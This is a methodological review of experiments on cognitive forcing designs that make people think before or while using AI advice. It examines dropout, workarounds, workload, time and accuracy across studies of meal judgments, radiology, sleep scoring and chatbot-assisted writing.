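### Who leaves, and who is left

Averages cover only the people who stayed, so differential dropout can make forcing appear to have an effect when it has none. In an invented example, 100 people get immediate advice and 100 get a forcing design. In each group, 60 people are motivated and judge 80% of cases correctly, while 40 are less motivated and judge 50% correctly. Forcing doesn't change anyone's accuracy, but it annoys half of the less motivated people so much that they leave. Average accuracy is then 72.5% among those who stay in the forcing group, compared with 68% in the immediate-advice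 group, where everyone stays.

| | Immediate advice | Forcing design |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 100 | 100 |
| Motivated people who finish | 60 | 60 |
| Less motivated people who finish | 40 | 20 |
| Average accuracy of those who finish | 68% | 72.5% |

The forcing design appears to raise accuracy by 4.5 points, but differences in who drops out can distort this figure. They can distort times in the same way. If motivated people take 80 seconds per case and the others take 40, and motivated people make up 60% of finishers with immediate advice and 75% with forcing, the average time is 64 seconds with immediate advice and 70 with forcing, even though forcing slowed nobody down.

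The basic remedy is for researchers to report how many of the people assigned to each condition started, finished and entered the analysis, and why the others didn't. Readers could then see that 20 people are missing, but not how accurate those people would have been. The forced group's accuracy would be 58% if all 20 had got every case wrong, and 78% if they had got every case right.

Lee bounds, a method from 2009, usually give a narrower range. Researchers trim the group that lost fewer people until both groups have kept the same share. Here they would remove 20 people from the immediate-advice group. If they remove the 20 least accurate, the group averages 72.5% and the apparent benefit of forcing disappears. If they remove the 20 most accurate, it averages 65% and the benefit is 7.5 points. For people who would finish under either design, the effect lies between 0 and 7.5 points. This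 assumes that forcing may cause some people to drop out, but that nobody who finishes with forcing would have dropped out without it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) includes a simpler version of this check. In a reading comprehension experiment, the AI group had two more people than the control group, so the researchers removed the AI group's two lowest scorers, leaving 83 people in each group. The AI group still solved fewer test questions, 78% compared with 89%, so uneven dropout of that size could not account for the gap.

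Dropout can differ between conditions even when the overall rate is low. In the second study in *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested whether conversations with AI weaken conspiracy beliefs, only 26 of 929 people left after the treatment had begun. Even after the researchers excluded people whose connection to the AI had failed at the start, 3.72% left the baseline AI treatment, compared with less than 1% in each of the other two conditions.

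The dropout rate also depends on where counting starts. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of voice conversations, reports 29.2% attrition, counting from the 870 people who passed an early attention check to the 616 in the final analysis. Counting from the 1,082 people who accepted the study would give 43%. Starting after the check makes sense for comparing dropout between conditions, since people who left before the treatment can't have been reacting to it. The difference between conditions was not significant, but it was close to the usual threshold (p = .064), so the result is only weak evidence that dropout was even.

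Dropout may have differed between conditions in an online forcing experiment that Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues published in January 2026. The researchers assigned people to conditions in rotation, so the groups should have started at almost equal size. The final groups contained 60 people with no forcing, 45 who answered questions about the AI plan's assumptions, 50 who answered "what if" questions and 59 who answered both kinds. The researchers describe the differences as minor and attribute them to people leaving before the end.

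The paper's main text does not give the number of people who started in each group, and whether "minor" is the right word depends on that number. If 60 people started in each, then 15 left the group with assumption questions and nobody left the group without forcing, which would almost never happen by chance. If 100 started in each, differences this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

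Even a real difference in dropout would not show that forcing caused it. The group that answered both kinds of question had the most extra work but ended with only one fewer person than the group with no forcing. Technical faults could also have affected some groups more than others.

The uneven group sizes still matter because the smallest group also had the lowest overreliance. If its least careful members had dropped out, its overreliance would look lower than it should. The four final groups also differed somewhat in Need for Cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Ghosh and colleagues treat that difference as non-significant, but it was at the threshold (p = .05). It may be due to chance or to selective dropout, and a table of how many people started and finished each condition would help distinguish the two.

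### Paid participants and voluntary users

Ghosh and colleagues paid participants £12.50 an hour for a session of about an hour. People who would abandon an annoying free tool within a minute may finish a paid study for the money. But a fixed fee can also increase dropout, because people in a slower condition earn less per hour, a reason to leave that they wouldn't have at home. Dropout in paid studies is therefore mainly useful for judging whether the comparison between conditions is fair.

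Selection can also start before researchers assign anyone to a condition. In its later study, METR offered developers $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of their AI-forbidden tasks. METR concluded that it was probably missing the people and tasks for which AI helps most. A forcing study with an unaided condition may now face the same problem, and counting dropouts after assignment would not reveal it.

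Data from ordinary use would be better, but it is hard to find published records of how often people skip, disable or abandon a forcing step in an AI tool they use by choice. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva says that users of consumer applications "typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands". This is an expert's opinion and may well be right, but the article gives no figures to support it.

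The nearest field evidence concerns a structured way of working with AI rather than a forcing design. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, who worked in pairs to write a one-page plan in 30 minutes. Half the pairs could use Microsoft Copilot however they liked. The others had to meet by video, discuss the plan aloud and then ask Copilot to write a draft from the transcript. Of the pairs told to follow these steps, 26.8% produced no document, compared with 4.1% of the other pairs.

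This is a large gap, but it does not measure how many people refused to follow the protocol, because some couldn't connect to the video meeting. All the protocol sessions also took place in the afternoon and all the others in the morning. Still, Farach and colleagues' handling of the missing documents is a good model for forcing studies. They kept each pair in its assigned condition whether or not it followed the protocol, treated failure to produce a document as a result in its own right, and calculated Lee bounds for document quality.

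### Workarounds

Chen and Gero (August 2026) found during development that people could easily get around their 20-word minimum for prompts, so they made the chatbot reject prompts that repeated the same sentence more than three times. One participant still got past this check by typing repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier answers into new prompts. Both met the minimum without having to explain what they wanted in more detail.

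Other responses are harder to classify. When a chatbot hid its text after 15 seconds, or showed it only while people held down four keys, some participants asked for shorter answers they could take in at once. Shorter answers reduced the friction, but participants still had to read them and write their own text. Chen and Gero count these requests as adaptations to the constraint, separate from attempts to restore the familiar way of using a chatbot.

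Some workarounds are necessary. Gould and colleagues cite a study of a hospital ward where staff developed 31 workarounds after barcode readers replaced manual data entry. Staff needed these workarounds for emergencies, damaged labels and products without barcodes. People may also work around a forcing step if it has no exception for urgent or obvious cases.

Workarounds make the time figures misleading. Typing a row of letters takes a few seconds, so if many participants did this, the forcing step would appear to take little time and do little good. A thoughtful 20-word prompt might take longer and achieve more. Chen and Gero could tell the two apart because they kept the text of every prompt. Ghosh and colleagues made a similar check. Their participants had to examine the assumptions behind at least one step of the AI's plan, and on average they examined more than one. That suggests real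 engagement, though the researchers also offered a bonus for good feedback, which everyday users would not receive.

Excluding people who bypassed the forcing brings back the problem of differential dropout, because people who cooperate with a tiresome step are probably more careful to begin with. Of the 165 people in Farach and colleagues' protocol condition, 77 never managed to meet their partner, 51 met but did not use Copilot together, and 37 followed the protocol. The researchers reported averages for these groups but gave no significance tests, because they sorted people into them after random assignment.

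## How much effort and time does forcing add when people judge a single AI recommendation?

Researchers studying single AI recommendations have rarely shown that forcing makes a task feel harder, though few measured effort well. Their results on time vary much more. Asking people to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation added no measurable time in one professional task and roughly doubled the session in another.

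### Effort in the meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues studied effort in a 2021 experiment with 199 US adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and then picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor, each from a list of about ten.

The researchers set a simulated AI to suggest replacing the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates, which was actually low in carbohydrates.

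Some people worked unaided. Some got immediate advice with an explanation, and one version also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Others used an on-request design, a decide-first design or the 30-second wait. Each person answered two blocks of 13 questions, using a different interface for each block. The first question in each block was practice. After each block, they rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

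| Statement | Unaided | Immediate advice with explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task was difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| The system was complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| I would use this system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| I trust the AI's suggestions | not asked | 3.91 | 3.72 |

The paper's abstract states that people gave the least favorable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but on average they did not rate the task as harder with forcing. The average difficulty rating was 0.02 points lower with the forcing designs. Judging by the standard errors, the true difference could be about 0.3 points in either direction, or 8 points on a 100-point scale. A large rise in difficulty is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

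People found the task clearly easier with either kind of AI support than alone. This is slightly odd for the decide-first design, because its users did everything the unaided group did and then had more to read. Perhaps the task felt less hard because they could check and revise their answers. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another on any rating, so we can't tell from the data whether this explanation is right.

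People rated the forcing designs significantly worse than immediate advice only on complexity. That rating doesn't isolate the burden of the forcing step, because people seem to have let the difficulty of the task affect their answers about the system. They rated the unaided interface the most complex of all, although it had only a photograph and two menus.

The rest of the evidence for the claimed tradeoff is correlational. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do better if they trusted it less, liked the system less and found the task more difficult. When the AI was right, those who found the task more difficult tended to do worse. As Buçinca and colleagues had predicted, people who found the interface less acceptable tended to do better when the AI was wrong.

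But a correlation between ratings and performance doesn't show that unpleasant designs work better. People who check every suggestion will probably find the task harder and catch more of the AI's errors, whichever interface they use. If the correlations include the unaided blocks, those blocks could also produce part of the pattern for difficulty and preference. People working alone found the task hardest and liked the system least, and they did best on these questions because no wrong advice misled them.

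With no completion times among the listed measures, the best guide to scale is that the whole study took 15 minutes on average. Spread over 26 questions, that is at most 35 seconds each, including the time for instructions and questionnaires. A 30-second wait is nearly as long. Anyone who sat through all 13 waits in a block spent six and a half minutes on them, and there is no sign that this improved their accuracy more than clicking a button would have. (Only about 44 people used each design, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.)

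### The accuracy offset

Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, as the researchers had hoped. In these cases, people removed the ingredient the AI had wrongly proposed 48% of the time with forcing and 64% with immediate advice. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing, up from 8%. Across all questions, however, they found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% with immediate advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

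If people did much better when the AI was wrong and no better overall, they must have done worse when it was right. The paper's tables give results for all questions and for those with wrong advice, but not separately for those with correct advice. The AI was wrong on 6 of the 24 scored questions (25%). With the forcing designs, people's success rate was 0.57 overall and 0.27 when the AI was wrong, so it was about (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 = 0.67 when the AI was right. The same calculation for immediate advice gives 0.72.

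| Share of questions with the right ingredient | Unaided | Immediate advice with explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (6 questions) | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (18 questions), estimated | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All 24 questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing thus lowered accuracy by roughly five points when the AI was right. This estimate comes from rounded means, and rounding alone could put the figure anywhere from three to seven points. The published means are also statistically adjusted, so they may not combine exactly. A person answering all 24 questions with forcing would choose an estimated 1.1 more correct ingredients where the AI was wrong and 0.9 fewer where it was right.

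Forcing looks slightly worse on a stricter measure, which also required people to choose the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, people got the full answer right in 9% of cases with forcing and 3% with immediate advice. Over all questions, the rates were 33% and 35%, again not significantly different. These figures imply that when the AI was right, people got the full answer right in about 41% of cases with forcing and 46% with immediate advice.

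The net effect of forcing on accuracy depends heavily on how often the AI errs. Given the gains and losses estimated for finding the ingredient, forcing would lower accuracy if the AI were wrong in fewer than about a fifth of cases. The simulated AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, only just often enough for forcing to improve accuracy. People might treat a more accurate AI differently, so this threshold is specific to this experiment.

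With forcing, people kept most of the benefit of correct advice. But when the advice was wrong, they still did far worse than unaided people (27% against 49%), because forcing removed less than half of the harm.

### Who found forcing unpleasant

Buçinca and colleagues also split people at the median score on a four-item version of the Need for Cognition questionnaire to check whether forcing mainly helped those who already enjoy effortful thinking.

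| | High Need for Cognition: immediate advice | High: forcing | Low Need for Cognition: immediate advice | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 2.50 | 2.70 | 3.27 | 2.96 |
| Complexity | 2.64 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 3.11 |
| Would use frequently | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |
| Trust | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Right ingredient when AI wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Full answer right when AI wrong | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

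People who enjoy thinking found the forcing designs significantly more complex, trusted the AI less and were less keen to use the system. None of the ratings changed significantly among those who enjoy it less. Difficulty ratings rose slightly in one group and fell slightly in the other. This may be noise, but the flat overall average could conceal opposite reactions.

With immediate advice, people with a high Need for Cognition followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for people with a low Need for Cognition, who made more mistakes of their own instead. This doesn't fit well with the explanation that the high group would have examined the suggestions anyway, so the forcing step only got in their way.

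The researchers concluded that forcing benefited people with a high Need for Cognition more. This seems to hold for the full answer, where they gained nine points and people with a low Need for Cognition gained three. For finding the ingredient, the gains were nearly the same, at 21 and 17 points. The researchers also tested each group separately, and a significant gain in only one group doesn't establish that the two groups' gains differ.

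### Extra steps after the advice is visible

Two more recent papers tested ways of making people think about a suggestion they can already see. They provide little evidence of how much effort or time the extra thinking adds, so they do little to fill the gaps in the 2021 data.

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested six additions to an AI's advice with 108 people recruited online, 18 for each addition. Participants chose 20 times which of two meals would better control a diabetic person's blood sugar. Each time, they chose alone, chose again after seeing the AI's pick, and could change their answer once more after seeing the addition. Because everyone decided alone first, any difference between groups reflects the effort and time the addition required beyond that first decision.

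Two of the additions were close to cognitive forcing. One had people enter their confidence in their own answer and in the AI's, and the other presented three questions meant to prompt reflection. The rest were a text explanation, labels on the food in the picture, confidence levels for the AI and the user, and a chart of how often the AI and the user had each been right. Chen and colleagues classify the confidence levels and the chart as forcing too, although a user can ignore both.

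The researchers asked how mentally demanding the task was, but they combined this rating with one of how consistent the AI's choices seemed. The combined score did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .26). This is weak evidence about workload, because if an addition made the task more demanding and the AI seem less consistent, the higher demand rating and the lower consistency rating could cancel out.

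The complexity ratings don't help either. The scale ran from 1 (very complex) to 7 (very simple), but the paper treats higher numbers as more complex. It reports that text explanations significantly increased complexity, from 5.1 to 5.8, but on the printed scale that rise means people found the AI simpler. In addition, the "before" ratings were of AI tools people had used in the past, so the change compares the study's AI with other products.

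The paper's text and tables are also inconsistent about which design people found hard to use. One addition scored 3.9 out of 7 for ease and usefulness, and another scored 5.3. The lower score belongs to the reflective questions in the text but to the performance chart in the tables. This matters here because only the questions resemble a forcing design.

Chen and colleagues calculated an "information load" for each addition, which was highest for the questions. They derived it from features such as text length, so it describes the interface rather than how hard people worked. Their suggestion that reflective designs hurt performance by increasing cognitive effort is plausible but is still a conjecture. Completion time is not among their listed measures, though a third look at every question must have taken some time.

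Another approach is to show only part of an explanation, which de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) tested in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, and performance varied with task difficulty and people's Need for Cognition.

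This result concerns reliance and does not show how partial explanations affect time or effort. They could increase or reduce either, since a partial explanation is quicker to read than a full one but leaves more for the user to work out. Partial explanations are also a mild form of forcing at most, because the suggestion is already on the screen and a user can accept it without reading any explanation.

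### Radiologists who answered first

The better evidence on time comes from professionals. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, 11 veterinary radiologists saw the AI's advice immediately and 8 had to decide before seeing it.

The mean time per image was 189 seconds (standard error 22) with immediate advice and 191 seconds (standard error 36) with the decide-first design. The medians were 152 and 139 seconds, respectively. The paper's wording leaves some doubt about which figures belong to which group. They are assigned here in the paper's usual order, but the means differ by only 2 seconds either way.

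Given these standard errors, the decide-first group's true mean time could plausibly be anywhere from 80 seconds shorter to 85 seconds longer than the other group's. That range is wide for a task of about three minutes, but it makes a doubling of the time very unlikely.

Part of the uncertainty comes from differences between the radiologists. The fastest averaged just over a minute per image and the slowest more than six. In a group of eight, a single six-minute reader raises the mean by about 20 seconds, so the groups could have ended up with similar times by chance. The researchers balanced the groups for experience and for previous work labeling images for AI, but only 19 of the 24 radiologists they selected took part. If they split the 24 evenly, the immediate-advice group lost one person and the other group lost four. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it makes the balance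 less certain.

Another possible reason is that the decide-first group hardly used the AI. After seeing its results, the eight radiologists changed 70 of their 10,560 judgments, or fewer than one for every four images. Even where they had disagreed with the AI, they changed only 5% of their answers. The timing data also show that they often spent little time on the results, so their task was close to an unaided reading.

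Immediate advice may have taken time to use. The AI flagged between three and four findings per image on average, and nearly half of the flags were wrong. Radiologists complained about having to "ignore" false flags and about searching for things they eventually decided weren't there. Fogliato and colleagues suspect that the immediate-advice group weighed the AI's results more carefully. When these radiologists saw a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 11% of cases, compared with 6% in the decide-first group. This is weak evidence at best, because the standard errors are 4 and 3 points and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion at all.

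The form probably also narrowed the gap. Everyone had to consider the same 33 findings and record what they saw, and the AI did not fill in any of the answers, so immediate advice could save little of that work.

The best documented of these reasons is that the radiologists rarely revised their judgments, and this affects how far the timing result applies elsewhere. Deciding first added little time here because they paid little attention to the advice afterwards. If a designer persuaded them to reconsider every disagreement, the step might be more useful, but it would add more time.

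Fogliato and colleagues used two NASA-TLX questions to measure workload, one on mental demand and one on frustration, each rated on a 7-point scale. The combined average was higher in the decide-first group (4.4) than in the other group (3.8). The gap equals 10 points on a 100-point scale, but it was not statistically significant in such a small sample. The decide-first group found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group.

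The groups differed most clearly in whether people felt that the AI made them faster. The immediate-advice group averaged 4.2 out of 7 and the decide-first group 2.5 (p = .05), although both groups took about the same time. People were rating the AI's effect on their speed, and advice that appears after the work is done can't speed it up, so the decide-first group may have been right. The immediate-advice group may have been too optimistic, but the study had no unaided group to test this against.

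### Sleep scorers who took twice as long

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, a study of eight professionals with at least four years of experience in sleep diagnostics. The participants reviewed sleep recordings and marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep that show up in the brain's electrical activity. Each session covered about three hours of one patient's sleep.

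The participants worked with the AI in four sessions. In two, they saw its suggestions from the start, and in the other two, they scored the whole recording themselves before going through it again with the AI. In one session of each kind, the AI also gave explanations, such as its confidence and the signals that had influenced it most.

Without explanations, the median session took 18 minutes when participants saw the advice immediately and 38 minutes when they had to decide first. With explanations, the medians were 36 and 66 minutes. Deciding first added 20 to 30 minutes, roughly doubling the time. Explanations had a similar effect, partly because the protocol required participants to engage with them, which made them close to a forcing step.

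The researchers varied the order of the sessions but always used the same recording for each type of session, so a slow session may partly reflect a difficult recording. The number of arousals doesn't obviously explain the gap. In the sessions with explanations, the decide-first recording contained fewer arousals over the whole night than the other one (209 against 230), yet it took nearly twice as long. Recordings can be difficult in other ways, though, and eight people are too few for a precise figure.

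The contrast with the radiologists is nevertheless too large to dismiss as noise, and a difference between the two tasks may explain it. Immediate advice lets a sleep scorer skip much of the search through hours of signals. One participant looked only at the events the AI had marked and finished in 5 minutes. A decide-first design prevents this shortcut, so part of the "added" time is time that immediate advice saves by letting people rely on the AI for the search.

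The sleep scorers also revised their work far more after seeing the AI's advice than the radiologists, who made almost no changes. Across the two decide-first recordings, the average number of marks per person rose from about 110 to about 154, as scorers added many of the AI's suggestions and seldom deleted their own marks. Going back through a long recording to make these changes takes time.

The second pass improved agreement with one standard but not with the other. Kraft and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed and false marks. The average rose from 0.42 to 0.56 against the clinical annotations from the dataset used to train the AI, but stayed at 0.57 against a consensus built mainly from the participants' own unaided marks. Both standards are biased, the first toward the AI and the second toward people working without it.

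People counted the total number of arousals, the measure doctors mostly use for diagnosis, more accurately in the decide-first sessions. They undercounted in most types of session, but by about 24 percentage points less when they had scored the recording themselves first. This comparison, like the one for time, is between different recordings.

The researchers describe questionnaires on usability, trust, comfort and enjoyment but no workload scale, so we can't tell whether felt effort changed when the time doubled. Six of the eight participants preferred to have the AI from the start. Explanations also roughly doubled the time, but participants rated their enjoyment at 9.0 out of 10 with them and 7.0 without.

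One participant said that scoring with explanations "went much faster". This was true when the advice appeared immediately, but in sessions where they had to decide before seeing it, they took about twice as long with explanations as without.

Kraft and colleagues give conflicting answers on whether practice would reduce the time added by deciding first. Their results describe the measured time as an upper bound that practice and a better interface would probably reduce substantially, but their discussion describes the extra pass as inherently time-consuming and unlikely to become much quicker with experience. The second view seems more realistic for the scoring itself, since the participants were already experienced scorers and a complete first pass leaves little to skip. The review afterwards might well get faster, but each participant did it only twice.

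## What does forcing add when people write or code with generative AI?

Forcing can use up all the time that a chatbot saves. In Chen and Gero's study (August 2026), people took an average of 3.15 minutes to write a short paragraph with an ordinary chatbot and about 4.5 minutes to write one alone. With six chatbots that each imposed a forcing step, the averages were about 5.2 to 6.6 minutes.

Whether that time is wasted depends on what people want from the chatbot, which is harder to define for writing and coding than for a single recommendation. A radiologist's finding is right or wrong, but a paragraph can be accurate without feeling like the writer's own, and a student can hand in working code without having learned anything. Three studies of forcing with generative AI therefore looked for different benefits: better memory and a stronger sense of ownership of a text, more errors caught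 in an AI's draft, and better programming later without AI.

### Six chatbots and a short paragraph

Chen and Gero's 24 participants were aged 18 to 44, and all but one had used generative AI for writing before. They wrote one paragraph alone, one with the ordinary chatbot and one with each forcing design, on topics such as nuclear power and universal basic income.

Two designs made users contribute more. The long-prompt chatbot required prompts of at least 20 words and gave short replies, and the tentative-answer chatbot commented on the user's own answer and then added ideas. Two others restricted access to the reply. The four-key chatbot blurred it unless users held down four keys, and the timer chatbot hid it again after 15 seconds and didn't let users copy it. The one-sentence and question chatbots provided less text.

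The table shows the average increase in each measure over the ordinary chatbot.

| Condition | Time (minutes) | Overall workload | Frustration | Ownership (1 to 5) | Recall (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing alone | 1.33 | 3.44 | 1.71 | 2.71 | 0.50 |
| Tentative answer | 2.0 to 2.3 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 1.04 | 0.07 |
| Four keys | 2.0 to 2.3 | 4.55 | 5.74 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| One sentence | 2.0 to 2.3 | 4.56 | 5.83 | 1.38 | 0.21 |
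| Timer | 2.0 to 2.3 | 5.65 | 7.54 | 1.21 | 0.29 |
| Questions only | 2.96 | 5.59 | 6.54 | 2.25 | 0.40 |
| Long prompts | 3.41 | 5.73 | 7.58 | 1.92 | 0.23 |

All six designs significantly increased workload and time compared with the ordinary chatbot. The long-prompt design more than doubled the time, and even the quickest design added over 60%.

The forcing designs took between 40 seconds and just over two minutes longer than writing alone, but Chen and Gero did not report a statistical test of this difference. For the four quicker designs, the difference could easily be due to chance, since the plausible ranges overlap a good deal. The difference is more convincing for long prompts, whose plausible range starts at 2.3 minutes above the ordinary chatbot's time, while the range for writing alone ends at 2.1 minutes above it.

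The ordinary chatbot saved people 1.33 minutes compared with writing alone. If a design makes people write the paragraph themselves, they lose that saving, which would account for less than half of the extra time with the question and long-prompt chatbots. The rest presumably went on composing prompts, reading replies and handling the interface.

Some of the extra time may also have gone into learning an unfamiliar tool. Participants used each forcing design for only one paragraph, whereas 22 of the 24 had already used ChatGPT. With practice, they might have become faster with the forcing designs. Unfamiliarity would not explain the differences among those designs, because all of them were new to the participants.

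People rated how much they agreed that they felt "a strong sense of personal ownership" over the writing. The average was 2.0 out of 5 with the ordinary chatbot and 4.7 when they wrote alone. Every forcing design raised the rating, and the question chatbot raised it most. The increase is less surprising given how people defined ownership. When Chen and Gero asked, 17 of the 24 said that it grows with the human share of the work, and a design that withholds finished text raises that share almost by definition.

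The memory tests are better evidence that people were mentally involved. After a roughly ten-minute interview and 50 arithmetic problems, participants saw the eight topics again and tried to reproduce what they had written. Recall averaged 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot, 0.78 with the question chatbot and 0.88 when people had written alone. Every forcing design except the tentative-answer chatbot raised recall significantly. In another test, people tried to pick their own sentence from four options. They succeeded 63% of the time with the ordinary chatbot and nearly always with the one-sentence and question chatbots. The other designs made no significant difference.

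Writing a short paragraph without the chatbot took less time than writing with any of the forcing designs. Writers working alone also felt more ownership of the paragraph, remembered it better and had the smallest rise in frustration. A chatbot might still supply facts or arguments that the writer lacks, but Chen and Gero did not measure the quality of the paragraphs.

### Why similar delays felt different

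Four of the designs added 2.0 to 2.3 minutes, but frustration rose by 2.3 points with the tentative-answer chatbot and by 7.5 with the timer. The increase with the chatbot was borderline significant (p = .05).

Writing alone raised mental demand by 6.7 points, about as much as the timer did (6.6), but raised frustration by only 1.7, so hard thinking doesn't explain the difference. People apparently minded working hard on a paragraph much less than working to see a reply.

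One likely reason is that the timer hid a reply the chatbot had already produced. A participant who lost access before finishing the reply, and had to unlock it again, called this "a waste of time". The tentative-answer chatbot took a similar amount of time, but people spent part of it writing down their own view before there was any reply to read.

*Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, an article from New York University's Tandon engineering school, covers the experiment discussed earlier in which a chatbot replied after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who got their answers after two seconds rated them as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did. Many of those who waited took the pause as a sign that the AI was "thinking". Users can't interpret a delay that way when the interface is plainly hiding a finished answer. No study has tested this explanation by directly comparing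 the two kinds of delay, and the chatbot's waits were much shorter than the time these forcing designs added.

Participants also compared their effort with what they got back. One described writing 100 words to get 50 as "not a good trade-off", and another felt they were writing for the sake of it. The long-prompt chatbot was the slowest and most frustrating design, so the extra minute or so it took may have added to the frustration.

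Participants also reacted differently to the same design. One found the question chatbot helpful because it suggested directions to think in. Another had already decided what to argue and wanted supporting information, so more questions got in the way. When Chen and Gero asked people to design their own writing chatbot, many wanted to be able to switch between questions and direct help.

The tentative-answer chatbot frustrated people least but did little for recall, while the timer chatbot raised recall more than any design except the question chatbot. Chen and Gero suggest that people could still adopt the chatbot's finished prose after giving a tentative answer. The timer chatbot blocked copying, so people had to put the ideas into their own words or retype the reply from memory. Testing a timer that allows copying would help show whether the timer or the copying ban improved recall.

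These results probably understate how unpleasant forcing can be. During development, Chen and Gero dropped some harsher ideas, including shaking text, random capital letters and long lockouts, because they seemed to obstruct people without helping them think.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh and colleagues (January 2026) studied a different part of writing with AI, the review of a finished draft. Their 214 participants, all from the UK or the US, each reviewed five drafts and saw the plan the AI had followed for each one, usually in six steps. In the second task, for example, the AI's draft was a 521-word analysis of 971 words of product reviews.

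The researchers planted errors in three of the five plans. One contained a wrong step, another left out a necessary step and the third included irrelevant ones. Each error carried over into the draft. After reading the plan and draft, people rated how ready both were for use. They then completed the forcing step, rated readiness again and wrote feedback for the AI.

One group answered the assumptions question by selecting an answer or writing their own. A second group identified the most critical step of the plan and then answered the what-if question. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

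Average workload did not differ significantly across the four groups (H = 2.99, p = 0.39). According to the paper's abstract, the assumptions question reduced overreliance "without increasing cognitive load". But a p-value of 0.39 only means that differences of this size would be common if the conditions were equally demanding, and they would also be common if the forcing questions added a modest amount of work. To show that the workloads were practically equal, the researchers would have to choose the smallest difference that would matter and show that the true difference is smaller.

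Several features of the study could hide a modest increase. Each person experienced only one condition and answered on a 5-point scale. The ratings also covered the whole task, and someone who has just read 1,500 words of reviews and analysis may barely notice a couple of extra questions. The questionnaire could detect some differences, since ratings differed clearly between tasks (p < .001). But everyone rated all five tasks, which makes that comparison more sensitive than one between separate groups.

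The group without forcing also did more than an ordinary chatbot user would. Before clicking "Proceed", they answered a question about the plan and judged whether the draft was ready. The comparison therefore shows what the forcing questions added to a review people had already started, not what the questions would add to casual use.

People in the three forcing groups also rated how mentally demanding the forcing step was. Unsurprisingly, ratings were lower for the assumptions question than for the two exercises together (p = .01). This result is weaker than it looks, because the analysis seems to have treated each person's five ratings as if they came from five people. The test pairs each rating from one group with each rating from the other. With one rating per person, groups of 45 and 59 would give only 2,655 pairs, but the reported statistic is 28,576.5.

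The paper also concludes that the what-if question was associated with higher cognitive load. The ratings don't establish this, since they did not differ significantly between the what-if and assumptions questions. Separate interviews with 12 people support it better. One of them described the what-if question as "more mental work than I expected".

The study doesn't report completion times, so it can't show how much longer people took with any of the forcing questions. They could have felt about the same effort and still taken several minutes more.

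### A conflict over accuracy

The accuracy results are harder to interpret. Before any adjustment, people who answered the assumptions question had the lowest rate of overreliance, and those who answered the what-if question had the highest. That difference was significant (p = .008), but neither group differed significantly from the group without forcing. The assumptions question may have reduced overreliance, the what-if question may have increased it, or both. The data therefore support the claim that the assumptions question worked better than the what-if question, but don't establish that it reduced overreliance compared with no forcing.

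The reported effect size implies that this test covered about 285 judgments, three from each of the 95 people in the two groups. Someone who misses one planted error is probably more likely to miss another, so these judgments provide less evidence than 285 judgments from different people would. The p-value is therefore probably too small.

Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for repeated judgments by the same person. It adjusts for the task and for differences between people, such as Need for Cognition and familiarity with generative AI. The outcome was whether people correctly identified the presence or absence of an error. The model should have provided a firmer version of the unadjusted result, but its printed figures put the four groups in exactly the opposite order:

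| Condition | Unadjusted rank for accuracy | Adjusted accuracy, as printed | Adjusted accuracy if the coding was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 (best) | 33% | 67% |
| Both exercises | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| No forcing | 3 | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 4 (worst) | 58% | 42% |

According to the printed figures, the assumptions question more than halved the odds of an accurate judgment compared with no forcing (odds ratio 0.45, p = .002), which would be a serious harm. But the paper describes the model as consistent with the unadjusted results, and its discussion still recommends the question.

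The reversed ranking is more likely to come from the analysis coding inaccurate judgments as 1 and accurate ones as 0 than from the adjustment. An adjustment can change a ranking, but it would be odd for it to reverse the whole ranking when the groups had fairly similar backgrounds. The task results also suggest reversed coding, because people were less accurate on drafts with planted errors before the adjustment but more accurate on them in the model. The appendix also describes the low figure for the assumptions group as a reduced likelihood of *incorrect* judgments.

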